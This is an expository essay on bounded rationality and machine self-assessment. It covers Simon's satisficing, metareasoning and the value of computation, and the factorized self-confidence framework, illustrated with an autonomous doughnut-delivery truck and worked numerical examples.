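# Bounded Rationality and What an Agent Can Assess About Its Own Assumptions and Objectives

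## What does it mean for a limited agent to assess itself?

Bounded rationality is rational choice as far as limited information, time and computing power allow. The idea began in economics, as a criticism of the all-knowing decision-maker of textbook theory, and later spread to psychology, philosophy and computer science. It applies to anything that has to act before it has worked everything out, such as a person selling a house or a robot crossing a town. "Agent" here means the algorithms, models and data that choose actions, not the hardware or the surroundings. Such an agent relies on a simplified model of its task and on an objective and data supplied by other people, and any of these may fit the task badly. Self-assessment is the agent's own estimate of whether it can do a task to a given standard. This is difficult because the agent has to make the estimate with the same limited means,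 and often from the same model, that it uses to act.

### Simon's limited chooser

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the social scientist Herbert Simon called for a drastic revision of "economic man", an imaginary figure who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable preferences, and can compute which alternative ranks highest on his own scale. Simon wanted to replace this "global rationality" with a kind of choice that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957.

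Under the classical rules of choice, the chooser must attach a pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know which outcome each action will bring, or at least the probability of each. The chooser must also be able to specify every outcome exactly, which, as Simon remarked, leaves no room for "unanticipated consequences". This last requirement is the hardest to meet in self-assessment, because more computing power would help with the ranking and the probabilities but would not by itself supply an outcome that the chooser never listed.

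Simon's alternative, which he came to call satisficing, is to examine options one after another and take the first that meets an aspiration level, the threshold for "good enough." In his example, the owner of a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable sale price. The owner may treat offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as both satisfactory, even though $25,000 is better, because offers may arrive one at a time and the owner has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon derived the best acceptance price for each day and found that to set it, the seller would need virtually complete information about the offers likely on all later days. A seller without that information can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. The aspiration level likewise rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

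For two middle-game chess positions, Simon estimated that sixteen further moves allowed about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them. But this approach relies on a simplified model, and Simon noted that such simplifications can create discrepancies between the model and reality.

He also observed that part of what we call the environment may lie inside the organism, since a limit on computing capacity constrains its choices just as an external obstacle does. He later compared the structure of the task environment and the actor's computing ability to the two blades of a pair of scissors that shape rational behaviour, an image quoted in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). It follows that nobody, including the agent itself, can judge an agent's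 ability by examining the agent alone. The same planner, with its code unchanged, may work well in a village and fail badly in a city.

### Two premises and a delivery truck

Israelsen and colleagues, most of them aerospace engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder, apply Simon's idea to machines, starting from two premises. The agent has finite computing power and limited access to information, so it reasons imperfectly. Its designers are boundedly rational too. The factors that affect the agent's success therefore divide into those the designers explicitly considered before deployment and those they did not.

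Designers' limits are arguably a bigger obstacle to self-assessment than the agent's own. Designers without limits could list the agent's limits in advance and build a check for each. Limited designers leave gaps in both the agent and its checks, and these gaps are likely to coincide because the same people built both with the same expectations. Israelsen and colleagues concede that with their method, and with statistical methods of introspection generally, an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

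The running example is an autonomous truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it and steal the cargo. Ground sensors provide readings of the gang's position. A human dispatcher, who has no detailed knowledge of the software, decides whether each run goes ahead.

The software treats the delivery as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model for sequences of choices under uncertainty. An MDP has four parts:

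- a set of states, S, which here are the possible joint positions of truck and gang;
- a set of actions, A: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay in place;
- a transition model, T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- a reward function, R, which here gives −100 for every time step on the road, −1000 if the gang catches the truck and +1000 if the truck reaches its destination uncaught.

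The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards, r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, and a solver is an algorithm that computes a policy. An exact solver has to sweep repeatedly through all states and actions, which takes too long for large problems. The truck therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current state to a limited depth to find a good approximate policy.

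Each of these parts contains design assumptions, which are things the design takes for granted about the task, the world or the agent itself. The states record two positions but not the weather, although unusual weather may affect the ground sensors. They also require the agent to know where the gang is at every step, so the sensors must be accurate and cover the whole network. The transition model assumes a typical gang. If fuel became expensive and the gang started to abandon each chase after a fixed number of steps, its next move would depend on how long it had been chasing, which the states do not record. The rewards were chosen by hand for illustration and leave out crushed doughnuts and speeding tickets. The solver's search depth is adequate only if nothing decisive happens beyond it, and its running time depends on the processor not overheating.

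Some departures from the design are harmless. A truck that can deliver doughnuts can most likely deliver bread or medical supplies on the same roads, but it may not be able to meet a demand to save fuel or avoid potholes that was added after the design was finished. A false assumption doesn't guarantee failure either. The gang's motorcycles may break down, so that the truck arrives safely even though its model was wrong. Conversely, even a perfect policy sometimes fails through bad luck. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence of whether the assumptions held.

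The truck is a convenient case because its designers wrote the model down. Many current AI agents are built around large language models and have no such document. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts them with classical planning software, whose hard problem was to search within a model that engineers had specified. The newer agents generate their courses of action as they go, using tools and working in surroundings that nobody has fully modelled. Part of their problem is to decide, while acting, what the model is, including which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether a step is reversible. Many of their assumptions are implicit in the trained network, where neither the designers nor the agent can simply read them. The MDP is still useful for identifying where these agents have to make assumptions.

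### What can be wrong, and when it can come to light

If the truck performs badly, the reward function may not match what the dispatcher wants, or the transition model may be wrong about the gang. The data behind a learned model may come from quiet suburban roads when the delivery is downtown. The solver may stop before it has found a decent policy. It is also possible that nothing is wrong with the agent and the task is hard because the only road to the destination runs past the gang's clubhouse.

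Some of these faults are easier for the agent to detect than others. To examine the solver, the agent can take the MDP as given and compare a quick solution with a slower and better one. It has no such internal comparison for the model and the objective, because the choice of states, transitions and rewards reflects what the designers knew and what the user wanted. Israelsen and colleagues describe the difficulty as growing the further one moves from execution towards the user's intentions. A forecast of the outcome is also only as good as the policy behind it, and an assessment of the policy is only as good as the model, so an agent may pass every test of its solver and still be solving the wrong problem.

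What an agent can check depends on when it checks. Before a run, the truck can simulate hundreds of deliveries and report the results while the dispatcher can still cancel. But the simulations use the truck's own model, and testing that model against reality requires records of real runs, which don't exist for a new road network. During the run, observations start to arrive. If the gang makes moves that had almost no probability under the model, the agent can treat this as a warning and recompute its forecast, if it can spare the computing time from steering. After the run, the record is complete and can guide repairs to the software or hardware, but it comes too late to help that delivery. In general, the evidence improves as the opportunity to use it shrinks, which is a problem for tasks where one failure rules out another attempt.

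### Why the standard comes from outside

Estimating whether an agent can do a task well enough requires a definition of "well enough". Israelsen and colleagues call this a competency standard, meaning the outcomes or behaviour an evaluator requires when judging the agent. The evaluator may be the dispatcher, the bakery owner, a city official or a separate piece of software, and their standards may differ. The owner may set a limit on damaged doughnuts, while the official counts complaints about the truck's driving. The agent may evaluate itself, but someone else still has to set the standard.

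One reason the agent cannot assess itself using the objective it already has is that the expected sum of rewards is an average, which hides how often the truck is captured, the thing a dispatcher most wants to know. Suppose the truck's rewards are not discounted and a run ends when the gang catches the truck. A direct route that reaches the destination after four steps on the road earns −400 + 1000 = 600, and one that ends in capture after four steps earns −400 − 1000 = −1400. If the gang catches the truck on a quarter of such runs, the average is 0.75 × 600 − 0.25 × 1400 = 100. A safe detour of nine steps earns −900 + 1000 = 100 every time. The two routes are therefore equal under the objective, even though the direct one loses the cargo on a quarter of trips.

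The numbers are also partly arbitrary. Doubling every reward doubles the expected total without changing any decision, so a value of 100 or 200 means little on its own. Israelsen and colleagues regard such rewards as tuning parameters that designers adjust until the behaviour looks right. An agent that assesses itself by a mistaken objective will also rate itself highly for doing the wrong thing.

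In Simon's theory, an agent's aspiration level falls when satisfactory options are hard to find, which makes it likely that the search will end in a choice. This is sensible for someone selling a house, but an agent free to lower its standard whenever it struggled would judge itself competent at nearly everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between the standard for judging a decision and the account of how someone reaches it. In its arithmetic example, teachers use different methods for children and adults, but the same axioms determine whether a sum is correct.

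Foster suggests that an agent behaves correctly if it decides reasonably, given what it knows and what it can do. This standard takes the agent's limits into account, so it is a fair test of its reasoning, but it is a poor guide for the dispatcher, who has to know whether the doughnuts will arrive. A truck that makes the best possible use of a slow processor may still fall short of the required delivery rate, which would make it rational within its bounds but not competent for the job. An external standard can also be flawed, since evaluators may set it carelessly or without knowing enough about the task.

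### Confidence and competence

Even with a fixed standard, an agent can misjudge its own ability. Israelsen and colleagues, whose software reports the truck's self-confidence as a set of scores, compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill in a field to overrate themselves in it. The knowledge these people lack is often the same knowledge they would need to see that they are doing badly. A machine can have the same problem. If the truck's model understates the gang's speed, that one error will lead the solver to choose a risky route and the simulations to predict a safe arrival on it, so the truck's self-confidence will be too high.

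An agent can test its confidence by comparing it with results. It is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the runs to which the truck gives an 80% chance of success should succeed. The Brier score is a common measure of the accuracy of such forecasts. It is the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if the run fails and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it succeeds.

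Because the error is squared, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q) when the true chance of success is q. The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so an agent cannot improve its expected score by shading its estimate up or down. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Over ten runs with nine successes, a truck that always forecasts 0.9 scores 0.09. With only five successes, it scores 0.41, while a truck that always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

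A truck can predict its own success accurately and still be bad at making deliveries. If the gang catches it on every run and it forecasts a zero chance of success each time, it has a perfect Brier score of 0 but never delivers any doughnuts. The dispatcher can still act on those forecasts by keeping the truck in the garage. Well-calibrated forecasts can also be of little use. If half of all runs succeed and the truck forecasts 0.5 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the dispatcher decide which runs to approve and which to cancel.

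Both measures also need a fair number of outcomes from conditions like those the agent is about to face. Before its first delivery on a new road network, the truck has only simulated outcomes, and a simulation that draws on the truck's own model will tend to produce outcomes that match the truck's predictions.

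## How much checking can an agent afford?

Every check takes time or computation that an agent could have used for something else. If the delivery truck simulates another hundred runs before it leaves the garage, the doughnuts arrive later. In computer science, metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. An agent's check on its own plan is also a computation, so the theory of metareasoning applies to it.

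### The value of a computation

In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out how much a decision-maker should pay for information before acting. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later applied similar reasoning to information that an agent produces for itself by computing. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) also draw this connection in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*. Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the chosen action, minus a penalty for computing. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to select computations*, write this value as VOC(c, b), where c is the computation and b is the agent's current beliefs. Both the improvement and the penalty include the effects of any further computations the agent will perform if it continues optimally after c. Stopping has a value of zero, so the agent should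 act as soon as no computation has a positive value.

Suppose a truck can take route A, which is certain to be worth 10, or route B, which is worth 14 with probability 0.25 and 6 otherwise. On average B is worth 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 6 = 8, so without a simulation the truck takes A. A simulation that determines B's value changes this choice only if B turns out to be worth 14, in which case the truck gains 4. The expected gain is 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the truck should run the simulation only if it uses resources worth less than 1, in the same units as the routes.

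If A were worth 15, the same simulation would have no value, because no result could make the truck switch. A computation is useful only if it can change what the agent does, however much the agent learns from it. This applies to self-assessment too. A truck with only one route and no way to cancel the run gains nothing by forecasting its own success, but the forecast becomes valuable once a dispatcher can cancel it.

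The probabilities in this calculation are the truck's own beliefs, and they may be wrong. An overconfident agent will tend to undervalue the checks that could correct it. If a faulty model puts the chance that B is worth 14 at 0.02 instead of 0.25, checking appears to gain only 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. If the check itself subtracts 0.5 from the truck's total, the truck will skip it, even though the expected gain is actually 0.25 × 4 = 1.

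Checks can also use up data. Hüllermeier and colleagues discuss automated machine learning, in which software tries out learning algorithms on a data set and keeps the best one. The software trains each candidate on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Examples held back for testing cannot also be used for training, so the software has to decide how to divide the data. One tool, auto-sklearn, saves time by starting with algorithms that did well on earlier data sets. Another, ML-Plan, uses its results so far to decide when to stop exploring and re-examine the leading candidates. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that existing tools make such choices in a provably optimal way.

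### Checks that pay off only together

Working out everything the agent might compute later is difficult, so many metareasoning methods estimate the value of each computation as if it were the last before the agent acts. This one-step rule can undervalue checks that are useful only in combination.

Suppose B is worth 14 if a bridge and a tunnel are both open, and 6 otherwise. Each is open with probability 0.5, independently, so the chance of 14 is still 0.25. The truck can check either one, and each check reduces its payoff by 0.2. If it finds the bridge open, B's expected value rises to 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 6 = 10, which only equals A's. If it finds the bridge closed, B is worth 6. Neither result gives the truck a reason to prefer B, so under the one-step rule the check is worth 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the same is true for the tunnel. The truck therefore sets off on A without checking anything.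 If it had checked the bridge first, and the tunnel only if the bridge was open, its expected payoff would have risen by 1, minus an average of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 for the checks.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the one-step rule may stop computing too soon but never continues when the optimal policy would stop. If one more computation is already worth doing, the option to continue afterwards cannot make it less worthwhile.

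It can still pick the wrong check to start with. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, imagine a robot at the edge of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2 and jumping a hole is worth 1, but a wrong guess destroys the robot, so it walks away for 0 unless it is certain. It has three tests:

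- Asking whether it is inside a building. "Yes" proves that the gap is a staircase, while "no" rules nothing out.
- Dropping a small item and listening for it to land. "Yes" leaves a staircase or a hole, and "no" leaves a hole or a canyon.
- Seeing whether it can walk around the gap. "Yes" leaves a staircase or a hole, and "no" rules nothing out.

When the true state allows either answer to a test, the two answers are equally likely. With time for one test, the robot should ask about the building, because no other single test can give it certainty and dropping an item is worthless on its own. With time for two, it should drop the item first, then ask about the building if it hears the item land, or try to walk around the gap if it doesn't. If there is a staircase, this plan identifies it half the time; if there is a hole, a quarter of the time. The expected value is therefore ⅓ × ½ × 2 +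 ⅓ × ¼ × 1 = 5/12. Starting with any other test gives at most 1/3.

The value of an action can also depend on how much thinking the agent can do afterward. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) gives the example of a chess player short of time, who may reject a complicated move because she won't be able to think through its consequences.

Despite these faults, one-step rules can work well. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), call the single-step assumption untenable in general. Yet they used it in a program for the board game Othello to choose what to examine next, and the program soundly beat one that used a standard search method and the same formula for judging positions. Their program also examined far fewer positions.

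### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. If the truck needs time to work out that its simulation is worth 1, it could first check whether that estimate is worth making, then whether the check is worth making, and so on with no obvious place to stop. Satisficing does not avoid the problem if the agent has to work out the best aspiration level.

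The statistician Leonard Savage raised a related worry about expected utility theory in 1967. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he considered a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, and the digit follows from what this person knows. To comply fully, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether one could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

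His worry also applies to the truck. The truck's model and the random numbers it uses determine a simulation's result, so a reasoner that knew all the consequences of its knowledge would learn nothing from running it. The simulation is useful only if the truck is uncertain about something its own knowledge already settles, which the standard theory does not permit. In 1983, I. J. Good proposed changing what the uncertainty is about. One imagines an accomplice who knows the digit but reveals only part of the description, then bets on what the accomplice knows. Other writers keep Savage's standard and measure how far an agent's probabilities fall short of it.

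The economist Barton Lipman (1991) addressed both problems in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*. In his example, a person chooses between $100 and an option that pays $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The person can read this rule and still not know which option pays more. Lipman models this by letting the agent regard some logically impossible states of the world as possible. Computation then rules these states out.

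Lipman next considers everything the agent could do about its uncertainty. It could try to test the number on a calculator, but it may not know how long that would take or whether the calculator can do it. It could buy a book of algorithms to help it choose a method, but it may be unsure about the book too. He starts with the basic actions and adds every procedure for resolving the uncertainty about them, then every procedure for resolving the uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. He asks whether this process reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every available way to resolve the agent's uncertainty about the options in the set.

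An ordinary infinite sequence of levels is generally not enough, because at each level the agent can ask only about the levels below, not about the whole sequence. It is enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and uses limited information, and the number of steps has a fixed bound. For the general case, Lipman continues the construction with transfinite ordinals, which extend counting past all the finite numbers, and proves that a fixed point always exists. At the fixed point no higher-level choice remains, so one can consistently assume that the agent takes the option it perceives as best.

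This result supports a way of modelling limited agents, but it gives the agent little practical help. The modeller works through the levels, and the proof does not show how to construct the fixed point. Lipman also takes the agent's perceptions as given and allows that they may be badly mistaken, so the "best" check may be a poor one. No procedure in his model can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the agent can never resolve all the uncertainty it faces, even at the fixed point.

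### Leaving the choice to the designer

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, respond to the regress by changing what has to be optimal. Asking for the best action at every instant ignores the time it takes to find that action. A chess program that is sure to find the right move eventually may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Asking for the best sequence of computations before each decision creates a second problem that is often harder than the decision. Designers control neither actions nor computations directly, but they do control the program that produces them. Russell and Subramanian therefore call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs the best program for its machine and its task:

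l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that the machine M can run.

Here E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of running the program in them. Some program is certain to meet this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many chess programs, so at least one must have the best expected tournament result, although nobody knows which.

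To show that designers can sometimes find such a program, Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads zip codes and sorts letters. The next letter may arrive at any time, and the machine must then act on the best reading it has. It can choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. Given the distribution of arrival times, an algorithm works out in advance which networks to run and in what order. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network, without using extra computing resources. Its performance also declined less as arrival times became more variable.

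This ends the regress for the sorting machine, which runs its networks in a fixed order and never has to consider how long to think. But it moves the problem to the designer, who has to search for the program and decide how long to search, also with limited time and knowledge. Moving it there makes sense because the designer can work without a deadline, test the result and spread the effort over millions of letters.

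The disadvantage is that the designer must supply the environments and their probabilities, the utility function, and the accuracy and running time of each network. Russell and Subramanian show that the agent could learn part of this. If the learned networks are within ε of the best available and the estimates of their quality are within ε<sub>q</sub> of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub>. This bound holds only if the training letters come from the same environment as the later ones. If the handwriting changes, the fixed sequence may become a poor one, and the machine as described cannot detect this. It also could not verify that its program was optimal to begin with, because it would have to compare that program with the alternatives the designer rejected.

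According to *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, designers of real-time search algorithms usually decide in advance how many actions the agent should commit to before it plans again. One well-known algorithm always commits to a single action, while others commit to the entire path they have found. The paper explores whether an agent can do better by making this decision as it goes.

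### How hard it is to choose checks well

Choosing which checks to run may itself be a very difficult problem for an agent. In complexity theory, a problem is tractable if some method solves every case in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to verify, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as these. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and theorists generally believe they are harder than NP-complete problems. Conitzer and Sandholm classify three basic metareasoning problems in these terms.

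One problem is how to divide time among several planning tasks. Suppose a newspaper company must plan delivery routes in three cities overnight and knows how much each hour of computing will save in each city. With five hours, it does best to spend three on one city and two on another, for a saving of 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, for a saving of 4, so one extra hour changes the whole plan. The problem is NP-complete even though the company can predict the savings perfectly. It becomes tractable if each additional hour always saves less than the one before, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they have a set-up phase that yields nothing at first. The proof also doesn't rule out methods that are fast when the numbers involved are moderate.

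An agent may also have to choose which options to evaluate. Suppose a prospecting robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, or not dig at all, and has time to test two of the three sites. The best plan is to test for silver first. If the silver is there, the robot should test for gold, because copper is worth less than silver and finding it would not change where the robot digs. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. Choosing the best first test is NP-hard in general, even if the agent can test each option only once, each test has two possible results, and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

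The robot at the gap illustrates the remaining problem, choosing tests that reveal the state of the world. This problem is NP-hard even when the true state fixes the answer to every test, and PSPACE-hard when some answers are random. Of the three problems, it seems the closest to self-diagnosis, in which an agent must find which part of its design is at fault. Conitzer and Sandholm do not see their results as an argument against metareasoning. The results concern worst cases and do not rule out methods that are usually fast or approximately right.

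Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, seem at first to reach a more encouraging conclusion. Their agent has a planning program for an MDP, and at each step it either runs the program a little longer or takes the action the program currently recommends. They treat this choice as a second MDP, whose states combine the state of the world with the state of the program. Solving the second MDP optimally takes time at most polynomial in the time needed to run the planning program to the end.

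The two sets of results are compatible because they measure difficulty against different things. Lin and colleagues prove a bound relative to the planner, so if planning takes exponential time, metareasoning may too. Conitzer and Sandholm measure difficulty against the length of the problem's description, and a short list of tests can lead to an enormous number of situations, one for each combination of answers. An MDP would need to list all of these as states, so a method that is polynomial in the number of states can still be exponential in the number of tests. The agents also face different choices, since Lin and colleagues' agent decides only whether to keep running its single planner, while Conitzer and Sandholm's agents have to choose among many computations.

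Lin and colleagues explain that even the polynomial result is of little practical use. Solving the second MDP takes appreciably more computation than solving the original one, so the agent must decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, and the regress returns. Constructing the second MDP by their method may also require running the planner to completion, which would already solve the problem the agent was deciding whether to work on. The result also assumes that the agent knows in advance how each step of the planner will turn out.

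### How well approximate methods work

Sezener argues that an agent with a good planner is often likely to do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it reaches the same solution using more computation. A limited amount of metareasoning can do better than either. Lin and colleagues tested this approach with a planner that keeps an upper limit on each action's expected cost and lowers that limit as planning proceeds. Their metareasoner assumes that another round of planning will lower each limit by no more than the last round did. From this it estimates whether the recommended action is likely to change and whether the reduction in expected cost would justify the delay. It uses the one-step assumption but repeats the estimate at every step, so planning can still continue for many steps.

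The test of the metareasoner used a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where winds push the agent about on its way to a goal. Each method ran 1,000 times per condition, with penalties for both planning and acting. The simpler methods planned for a fixed number of rounds at the start, or planned at each step with a fixed probability. In the basic version of the grid, the agent's starting policy incurred more than ten times the penalty of the optimal one, so planning could help a lot. The better of two versions of the metareasoner beat even the best-tuned simpler methods on this grid at every setting of the penalties. It also did well when planning and acting were heavily penalized in the starting cell, because it moved away quickly and planned elsewhere.

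The metareasoner gained little when the wind could carry the agent away from the goal during planning, and one to three rounds of planning at the start were nearly optimal. The metareasoner sometimes planned for longer, and the agent drifted into cells it had never visited. It had no record there of how earlier planning had gone, so it had to plan again, and it drifted further. The metareasoner did much better when Lin and colleagues added a helpful wind along the northern edge, which gave the agent a way to recover. They also tried to predict the benefits of several rounds of planning at once, which should in principle correct the one-step rule's tendency to stop too soon, but the prediction errors accumulated and performance was poor.

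These experiments penalize the agent for planning and moving but apparently not for the metareasoner's own calculations, which Lin and colleagues designed to be quick. Callaway and colleagues included this overhead in an emergency management scenario, and their method, which learns how to select computations, was still useful. It was also nearly optimal on three test problems: deciding when to stop computing, dividing computation between options, and planning. Learning in advance reduces the agent's work when time is short, but what it learns helps only if the practice problems resemble the ones it later meets.

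## Can an agent predict how well it will do if its model is right?

An agent with a model of its task can forecast its own results by simulating its policy many times and looking at the spread of outcomes. If the model is right, the agent can make this forecast as accurate as its computing time allows. But a dispatcher can't do much with a list of a thousand simulated deliveries, and a forecast of poor results may reflect either a hard task or poor planning. The truck's self-confidence scores are meant to address both problems. They come from a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), which Israelsen and colleagues describe in full in their paper on the doughnut truck.

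FaMSeC is meant to give a planning agent a measure of its own reliability. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, compare this aim to what a well-tuned Kalman filter does. The filter is a standard algorithm for estimating quantities such as a vehicle's position from noisy readings. It also calculates how large its own error is likely to be, and engineers can test that figure against simulations and real sensor data. An earlier scheme required human experts to enter a confidence value by hand for each situation the machine might meet, whereas FaMSeC calculates the values from quantities the agent already produces while setting up and solving its task.

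### Five indicators

The framework is "factorized" because it divides self-confidence into separate indicators, one for each part of the decision process that might let the agent down:

- Outcome assessment measures whether the likely results of the agent's policy meet the evaluator's standard.
- Solver quality measures whether the solver's approximations are good enough for this task.
- Model and data validity measures whether the agent's model is a good enough stand-in for the real world.
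- Alignment with user intent measures whether the agent has correctly translated what the user wants into a task.
- Past experience measures what earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest about this one.

Each indicator compares something about the agent with an external standard, and confidence rises with the margin between them. Israelsen and colleagues take this idea from engineering, where designers trust a component more if it has a large safety margin and less if they are unsure of the loads on it.

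*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of an athlete to explain why outcome and solver quality need separate indicators. A very capable player may know that her team is too far behind to win, which corresponds to high solver quality and a poor outcome assessment. A less capable player may be too naive to judge the state of the game, so her forecast is unreliable.

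Changes to the task or the solver should affect the indicators differently. If the truck has to stop somewhere far from its destination, the outcome assessment should fall. If the solver runs more simulations before each move, solver quality should rise. Dividing the roads into shorter segments may make the model more realistic, but it also gives the solver more to search, so solver quality may fall unless the truck gets more computing time.

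So far, Israelsen and colleagues have worked out formulas only for outcome assessment and solver quality. In both, they assume that the model describes the task perfectly and that the agent has understood the user.

### Scoring the outcome

The outcome score starts with the worst result the evaluator will accept, such as a total reward of 0. The truck simulates its policy many times and records how far each run ends above or below this standard. Let U be the average excess, counting runs below the standard as zero, and L the average shortfall, counting runs above it as zero. The score is then

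(U − L) / (U + L),

which ranges from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the standard.

Suppose a run earns +100 with probability 0.7 and −200 with probability 0.3, and the standard is 0. Then U = 0.7 × 100 = 70 and L = 0.3 × 200 = 60, so the score is 10/130, or about 0.08. The truck usually meets the standard, but its losses are large enough to cancel most of the gain. A version that counts only how often the truck meets or misses the standard, not by how much, would give 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

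The score can distinguish between policies that the truck's objective rates equally. In the earlier example, the risky direct route had the same average reward as the safe detour, which always earned 100. With a standard of 0, the direct route has U = 0.75 × 600 = 450 and L = 0.25 × 1400 = 350, so it scores 0.125, while the detour scores 1. If the evaluator raises the standard to 200, the detour always falls short and scores −1, while the direct route scores about −0.14. Because the choice of standard can reverse the ranking, it may help to report the score for a range of standards.

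The average result still strongly influences the score, because U − L always equals the average minus the standard. The score is therefore positive whenever the average is above the standard, even if the gang catches the truck on a quarter of its runs. The spread of results affects only how far the score is from zero.

Israelsen and colleagues call a measure like this a meta-utility, a way to value the agent's results separately from the objective it used to choose its policy. They write that the two should ideally agree, so that a policy with a higher expected reward also gets a higher score. Their formula does not guarantee this. If the chance of capture on the direct route fell from 25% to 24%, that route's average reward would rise to 120 and the truck would choose it over the detour. The truck would then report a confidence of about 0.15, although the detour would have scored 1. Because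 the truck reports the score but does not use it to choose a route, the dispatcher might cancel the run without learning that a safe route existed.

The designers also considered a formula from cumulative prospect theory, psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than gains, and exaggerate the probability of extreme outcomes. A score based on this formula might be closer to a supervisor's sense of risk, but the designers would need to estimate how each supervisor weighs losses and probabilities. The ratio of U to L, which comes from the analysis of financial portfolios, requires only the simulated results and a standard.

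This simplicity has drawbacks. A truck certain to beat the standard by 1 point gets the same score as one certain to beat it by 1,000. Very different risks can also produce the same score. A 99% chance of finishing 10 points above the standard with a 1% chance of finishing 495 below it gives U = 9.9 and L = 4.95, for a score of one third. A 1% chance of finishing 1,980 above with a 99% chance of finishing 10 below also gives a score of one third. A dispatcher would probably want to know which risk the truck faced. Squaring the margins before averaging them would distinguish the two cases, but supervisors without technical training would find the result harder to interpret.

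### What the outcome score measures on the road

Israelsen and colleagues tested the outcome score on trucks with optimal policies, which an exact solver can find when the road network is small. They set the standard at a total reward of 0. To meet it, the truck has to reach its destination uncaught within ten steps, since it loses 100 points per step and gains 1,000 on arrival. In 10,000 simulated deliveries on one typical network, the truck succeeded slightly less often than the gang caught it, so the score was negative. Because the policy was optimal, the low score reflected the difficulty of the task.

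They then ran 1,000 simulations on each of three other road networks. On the first, the truck could not reach its destination without being intercepted, and the score indicated no chance of success. On the second, the truck had a better chance of escape but few paths to its destination, and the score was still low. The third had several paths and escape routes, and the score was much higher. The scoring method and the method for finding the policy were the same each time, so the differences in score came from the road networks.

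In these tests, total reward mostly measures how quickly the truck arrives. A truck that dodges the gang for twelve steps and then delivers every doughnut intact earns −1,200 + 1,000 = −200, which counts as a failure. If the dispatcher cares more about the cargo than the time, total reward is the wrong measure of success.

A later version, generalized outcome assessment, avoids this by having the evaluator rank the possible results from worst to best. Suppose the ranks are 0 for a lost cargo, 1 for a late delivery, 2 for a punctual delivery with some damage and 3 for a perfect one, and the standard is rank 2. A result below the standard counts for the number of ranks it falls short. A result at or above the standard counts for the number of ranks it exceeds it by, plus one, so just meeting the standard earns some credit. If the four results have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then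 U = 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1 and L = 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, for a score of about 0.47. The evaluator no longer has to express everything in reward points, but the method treats the step from a lost cargo to a late one as equal to the step from slight damage to none. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* applies it to an uncrewed aircraft on a surveillance mission with several targets, and reports that the scores captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve critical outcomes.

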